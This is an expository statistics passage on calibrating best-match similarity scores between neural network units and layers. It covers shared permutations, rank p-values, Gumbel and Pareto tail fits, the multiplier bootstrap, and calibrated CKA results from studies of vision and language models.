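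### One shuffle for every candidate

The procedure for one target has four steps:

1. Find the target's best-match score $s$ among the $M$ candidates.
2. Draw a random permutation of the $n$ inputs and reorder every candidate's activations by it, leaving the target unchanged.
3. Recompute all $M$ correlations and keep the largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with $K$ different permutations, and compare $s$ with the $K$ shuffled maxima.

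Within each repetition, every candidate must receive the same permutation. This preserves the correlation between any two candidates, so near-duplicates still add little to the maximum. Shuffling each candidate separately would make them independent. In the earlier set of 32,000 candidates, where 100 directions each appear 320 times, this would raise the expected maximum from 2.51 to 4.13 standard deviations.

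Shuffling also keeps each unit's activation values. For units that fire on ten of a million tokens, about 96% of the shuffled maxima would be 0.1 or more. This is the correct proportion under chance, and shuffling gives it without a formula for how often two units fire on the same token.

The worked example can be solved exactly because its five tokens have only 120 possible orders. The highest of the four correlations is 0.5 or more in 84 of them, so chance alone produces a score at least as high as candidate C's 70% of the time. The average maximum over the 120 orders is 0.57. Shuffling separately for each candidate would give a lower average, 0.52, because several of these candidates are negatively correlated with one another. Candidates C and D, for example, correlate at −0.7, so an order that gives one a low score tends to give the other a high one.

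### The rank p-value

With more than a few inputs, there are too many permutations to list, and a random sample has to suffice. The p-value is then

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{k: s^{(k)}\ge s\}}{K+1}$$

where $s^{(k)}$ is the maximum from the $k$-th shuffle. If the target is unrelated to the candidates and the inputs are interchangeable, the real pairing is just one more random pairing. The observed score is then equally likely to take any rank among the $K+1$ scores, so $p$ is at most 0.05 no more than 5% of the time. This holds for any $n$, any $K$ and any distribution of activations. The 1 in the numerator counts the observed score itself and prevents a p-value of zero.

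*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) credits this use of the maximum to Westfall and Young (1993). Their maxT method tests many hypotheses at once by comparing every test statistic with the permutation distribution of the largest one. Here the test statistics are the candidates' correlations with the target. If no candidate is related to the target, the probability that any correlation exceeds the 95th percentile of the shuffled maxima is about 5%.

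This accounts for the search over candidates but not for the number of targets. With 32,768 targets that have no counterpart, about 1,640 would still pass at the 5% level. A Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of targets, requires a p-value below about 0.0000015, which takes at least 655,000 permutations per target to reach.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less demanding because it limits the expected share of false matches among the accepted ones. With 200 permutations, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, so the procedure can accept matches while limiting that share to 5% only if about a tenth of all targets reach this p-value. An alternative is to take the maximum over all targets as well as all candidates, but this sets the same threshold for every target. Rarely active units, which have the highest chance maxima, would determine the threshold for frequently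 active ones.

### Fitting the tail when permutations are few

A fitted curve can estimate p-values below $1/(K+1)$. Each shuffled maximum is the largest of $M$ correlations, so the Gumbel distribution is a natural choice. If the $K$ maxima have mean $m$ and standard deviation $v$, matching these two values gives

$$\hat a=\frac{\sqrt6}{\pi}\,v,\qquad \hat b=m-0.577\,\hat a,\qquad p\approx1-\exp\!\left(-e^{-(s-\hat b)/\hat a}\right)$$

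In the earlier example of 100 images and 1,000 independent candidates, the chance maximum has a mean of 0.319 and a standard deviation of 0.033. The fitted Gumbel distribution gives the correct 95th percentile, 0.38, but for a score of 0.5 it gives a p-value of about 0.0005, while the exact value is 0.00006. The fitted p-value is too large because the Gumbel distribution's upper tail falls exponentially, while the true tail falls faster. This error makes the test conservative, but it grows with the score.

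The generalised Pareto distribution fits the tail more flexibly. It describes only the maxima above some high level $u$:

$$P(\max>u+y)\approx P(\max>u)\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

A negative shape parameter $\xi$ gives the tail a finite endpoint, which suits a correlation because it cannot exceed 1. If $u$ is 0.38 and $\xi$ and $\sigma$ match the exact tail there, the p-value for a score of 0.5 is 0.00005. In practice, the researcher must estimate both parameters from the maxima above $u$. Only about ten of the maxima from 200 shuffles exceed the 95th percentile, which is too few to estimate $\xi$ reliably.

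Neither curve fits very sparse units well, because their shuffled maxima take only two or three distinct values. Pooling the shuffled maxima of targets with similar firing rates works better for these units. Each permutation of the second network gives one shuffled maximum per target, so 200 permutations with a large dictionary give millions of maxima to pool.

### The multiplier bootstrap

Fan and colleagues use random noise instead of shuffled data. They draw independent standard normal numbers $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_n$, one per observation, and correlate them with each candidate. If $x_{ij}$ is the activation of candidate $j$ on input $i$, the simulated correlation is

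$$r_j^*=\frac{\sum_i\xi_i(x_{ij}-\bar x_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_i\xi_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i(x_{ij}-\bar x_j)^2}}$$

The largest $|r_j^*|$ is one simulated chance maximum, and redrawing the noise gives another. All candidates share the same noise, so their simulated scores have the same correlation matrix as the candidates, as they would under a shared permutation. The method is called a multiplier bootstrap because the noise multiplies the observed data.

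Fan and colleagues proved that the simulated distribution approaches the true one when neither the target nor the candidates have heavy tails and $n$ is large relative to a power of $\log M$. They also tested the method in simulations with 2,000 candidates and 400 to 1,200 observations. Averaged over 200 data sets, the bootstrap maxima for a single best candidate exceeded the true 95th percentile between 4.3% and 5.2% of the time. Dependence among the candidates had little effect on this accuracy.

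The bootstrap does not use the target's activations, so the same simulated maxima can be used for every target. This saves computation but makes it unsuitable for sparse features. In the earlier example with ten firings per unit, the bootstrap gives a chance maximum of about 0.004 instead of 0.096, because noise that is non-zero on every token cannot reproduce the effect of one shared firing. Permutation gives the correct value because it keeps the target's sparsity.

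### Ninety people and 47,292 probes

Fan and colleagues applied the bootstrap to their gene-expression data from 45 Japanese and 45 Han Chinese people. The target was the expression of CHRNA6, a gene studied in connection with nicotine addiction, and the candidates were 47,292 other probes, each measuring the expression of a gene. If the probes were independent and normal, the exact formula would give the largest absolute correlation with any single probe a mean of 0.44 and a 95th percentile of 0.49.

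Their model combined the 25 probes that the lasso selected, and searching over combinations raises the chance level much further. The bootstrap estimates the highest correlation that any combination of 25 probes would reach with an unrelated target.

| Probes in the model | Observed correlation | Median chance maximum | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
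| 4 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 25 | 0.92 | 0.995 | 0.998 |

The correlation of 0.92 is therefore well below what an exhaustive search would find by chance. Fan and colleagues conclude that only the three-probe model beats chance at the 10% level, but by their own figures the two-probe model does too, by a wider margin.

The comparison is strict because the chance maximum comes from searching for the best possible combination, and the lasso searches less thoroughly. A lasso model that falls short of the chance maximum may still contain real predictors, as happened in the simulations with known predictors. A fairer baseline for any matching method would come from running the same method on shuffled data.

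Fan and colleagues also tested a standard assumption of such models, that the part of the target the model leaves unexplained is unrelated to every probe. The largest absolute correlation between this residual and any probe was 0.49, with a bootstrap p-value of 0.001. A second fitting method gave a largest correlation of 0.44 and a p-value of 0.016. They consider this very strong evidence against the assumption.

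Treating the probes as independent would have given p-values of about 0.05 and 0.57 for the same two correlations. The bootstrap gives different values because it reproduces the correlations among the probes and accounts for the variation that the fitted model has already removed from the data. In the second case, ignoring both would have made a significant result look ordinary.

### Calibrating the maximum over layers

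Searching for the best match also inflates similarity scores between whole layers. Gröger and colleagues re-examined the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis holds that as neural networks grow, their representations become more alike, even when one network processes images and the other text. Studies of this kind often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest similarity. If the networks have $L_A$ and $L_B$ layers, the maximum covers $M=L_AL_B$ pairs, so the search grows with network depth.

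Gröger and colleagues bound the effect without assuming that the pairs are independent. Suppose every chance similarity has mean $\mu$ and exceeds $\mu+t$ with probability at most $e^{-t^2/(2\sigma^2)}$. The probability that any of the $M$ similarities exceeds this level is at most $M$ times as large, and integrating over $t$ gives

$$E[\max]\le\mu+\sigma\sqrt{2\ln M}+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\ln M}}$$

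which is at most $\mu+3\sigma\sqrt{\ln M}$. The bound shows how slowly the inflation can grow, but it is too loose to serve as a baseline. For a similarity between 0 and 1, the only general guarantee is that $\sigma$ is at most 0.5. Two networks with 24 and 32 layers have 768 pairs, for which the bound is then above 1 and rules out nothing.

The mean $\mu$ can also be far above zero, unlike the mean of a single chance correlation. A common measure of layer similarity is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). For centred activation matrices $X$ and $Y$, with one row per input, it is

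$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Every chance covariance between a unit in one layer and a unit in the other adds a positive amount to the numerator. For two unrelated layers with the same effective dimension $D$, the ratio is roughly $D/(n+D)$. With eight times as many dimensions as inputs, it is 0.89 before any search over layers.

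To correct both problems, Gröger and colleagues permute the inputs of one network, apply the same permutation to all its layers, and recompute the maximum over layer pairs. The threshold $\tau$ is the value at rank $\lceil0.95(K+1)\rceil$ when they sort the observed and shuffled maxima together. For 200 permutations, this is the 191st of 201 values. They then report

$$T_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{T-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

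where $T$ is the observed maximum. This is zero for anything at or below the threshold and 1 for perfect similarity.

Gröger and colleagues first tested the method on unrelated artificial networks. As the number of layers rose from 2 to 128, the highest raw CKA rose steadily, while the calibrated maximum stayed stable. Correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum did not work, because taking the maximum still selected the pairs with the largest chance deviations. The null distribution has to describe the reported statistic, including this selection. In a separate test of the number of permutations needed, the threshold became stable after about 50, and they recommend at least 200. That is enough for a 5% threshold, but not for the very small p-values that a test of thousands of targets may require.

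### Which convergence claims survived

Gröger and colleagues then compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images. For each similarity measure, they calculated how strongly the score rose with the language model's capability, before and after calibration. The table includes mutual nearest neighbours, which is the average share of an input's ten nearest neighbours that are the same in both networks, and CKNNA, which is a version of CKA restricted to those shared neighbours.

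| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation with capability, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a Gaussian kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| CKNNA | 0.87 | 0.87 |

They conclude that the evidence for convergence in global structure largely disappears, but the evidence for convergence in local neighbourhoods remains. The second conclusion is stronger. The neighbourhood measure has a chance level of only $k/(n-1)$ for $k$ neighbours, or about 0.01 here, so calibration removed little. The first conclusion depends more on the measure, since the two standard versions of CKA keep a moderate correlation with capability and only the unbiased version loses it entirely. The results were the same at significance levels of 1% and 10%, and comparisons of video and language models showed the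 same pattern.

After calibration, the models still agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are. CKA with a very narrow Gaussian kernel depends on exact distances between close neighbours. Its raw values were near 1, but calibration brought them close to zero. For most pairs of models, the similarity was not significantly different from chance, so a raw value near 1 can be uninformative.

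### Shuffled images across 162 vision models

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) applied a permutation baseline to individual dimensions instead of whole layers. They recorded how 162 vision models responded to 22,248 images of objects and reduced each model's similarities between images to 50 non-negative dimensions. Each dimension assigns every image a weight, so dimensions from different models can be compared directly. For each pair of models, they matched the dimensions one to one to maximise the total squared cosine. A dimension's universality is its average squared cosine with its partners in the other 161 models.

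Non-negative vectors have positive cosines even when they are unrelated. If two dimensions each give equal weight to a random half of the images, their expected squared cosine is about 0.25. If each covers a random 5%, the expected value is about 0.0025. Without a correction, dimensions that cover many images would look more universal than selective ones.

Mahner and colleagues therefore shuffle the images in the other model's matrix. All 50 dimensions move together, which preserves their weights and their relations to one another but breaks their link to particular images. After this correction, the scores of the 8,100 dimensions ranged from 0.0003 to 0.54. Repeated analyses of the same model had a median agreement of 0.84, which serves as a practical ceiling, and the most universal dimension reached 64% of it.

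The corrected ranking agrees with human judgments that were not used in the matching. Raters found no interpretable theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions, but in only 4% of the most universal ones. This supports the order of the scores but, as with Dalvi and colleagues' neuron ranking, does not show that the zero point is correct.

### Subtracting, standardising or thresholding

There are several ways to correct a score using the null maxima. The table applies four of these corrections to the expected best-match scores from the example of 100 images and 1,000 unrelated candidates, with a threshold of 0.38.

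| True correlation | Expected score | Minus the null mean | In null standard deviations | Rescaled above the threshold | Kept if above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 2.7 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 5.5 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 14.5 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

Unlike subtraction, the rescaled score of Gröger and colleagues keeps a perfect match at 1, but it still understates all other matches, moderate ones the most.

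Standardising measures the strength of the evidence for a match rather than the strength of the match. With a million independent inputs, the null standard deviation falls to about 0.00035, so a correlation of 0.1 lies about 275 standard deviations above the null mean, while the true match of 0.8 in the table scores 14.5. Gröger and colleagues also found that standardised scores work poorly when the null distribution is skewed, whereas subtraction and their rescaled score both brought the scores of unrelated layers to appropriate baselines.

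Keeping the raw score when it exceeds the threshold gives the best estimate of how well units match. The earlier mixture of targets with and without counterparts has a true mean of 0.24. This method gives 0.25, while the rescaled score gives 0.20 and subtraction gives 0.14. However, it drops real counterparts whose scores fall below the threshold.

With a million independent inputs, the null mean is only about 0.003, so subtraction, rescaling and thresholding barely change a moderate score. The choice of null hypothesis then matters far more than which correction is used.

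### What a permutation test leaves out

A permutation tests only the sampling null, which is very easy to reject on a large text sample. In the GPT2-medium comparison, the chance maximum under this null is about 0.0004 for independent tokens, so a best match of 0.01 would be highly significant, although it is far too weak to suggest that two neurons do the same thing. Shuffling whole passages accounts for the dependence between neighbouring tokens but raises the chance maximum only slightly.

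In the layer comparisons, all 204 pairs of vision and language models were significant at the 5% level, and most had the smallest p-value possible with 500 permutations, even on measures that showed no convergence. Two networks that process related inputs are almost never completely unrelated, so rejecting the hypothesis that they are unrelated is weak evidence that they learned the same features.

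Calibrated CKA can be high even when neither network has learned anything. If the inputs vary in only a few dimensions, wide random linear maps approximately preserve the distances between them, so two unrelated random networks agree closely on which inputs are similar. Shuffling destroys that agreement, so the calibrated score would be high. Gröger and colleagues found that calibrated CKA stayed at zero when they passed the same random inputs through two unrelated random networks, but this cannot hold for every kind of input.

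Untrained networks are a useful additional control because they receive the same inputs as trained networks but lack the effects of training. In Mahner and colleagues' study, untrained networks and raw image pixels scored near the bottom of the scale. Shared images alone therefore do not explain the trained models' high universality scores, although trained models could still share a low-dimensional structure that untrained ones lack.

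A restricted permutation can preserve some of the shared structure. Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffling within groups when the inputs are not interchangeable, and the same method can hold a known source of similarity fixed. For example, a researcher could shuffle activations only among tokens that are the same word. Two features that respond to the word "bank" would still correlate after this shuffle, so the chance maximum would include the similarity due to the word itself. Features would exceed that maximum only if they also agreed on the context, such as whether "bank" means a riverbank or a lender.

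This works only for sources of similarity that the researcher can name. To preserve the whole shared subspace, the researcher has to replace the permutations with random rotations of the second network's units. The rank p-value then tests the random-direction null.
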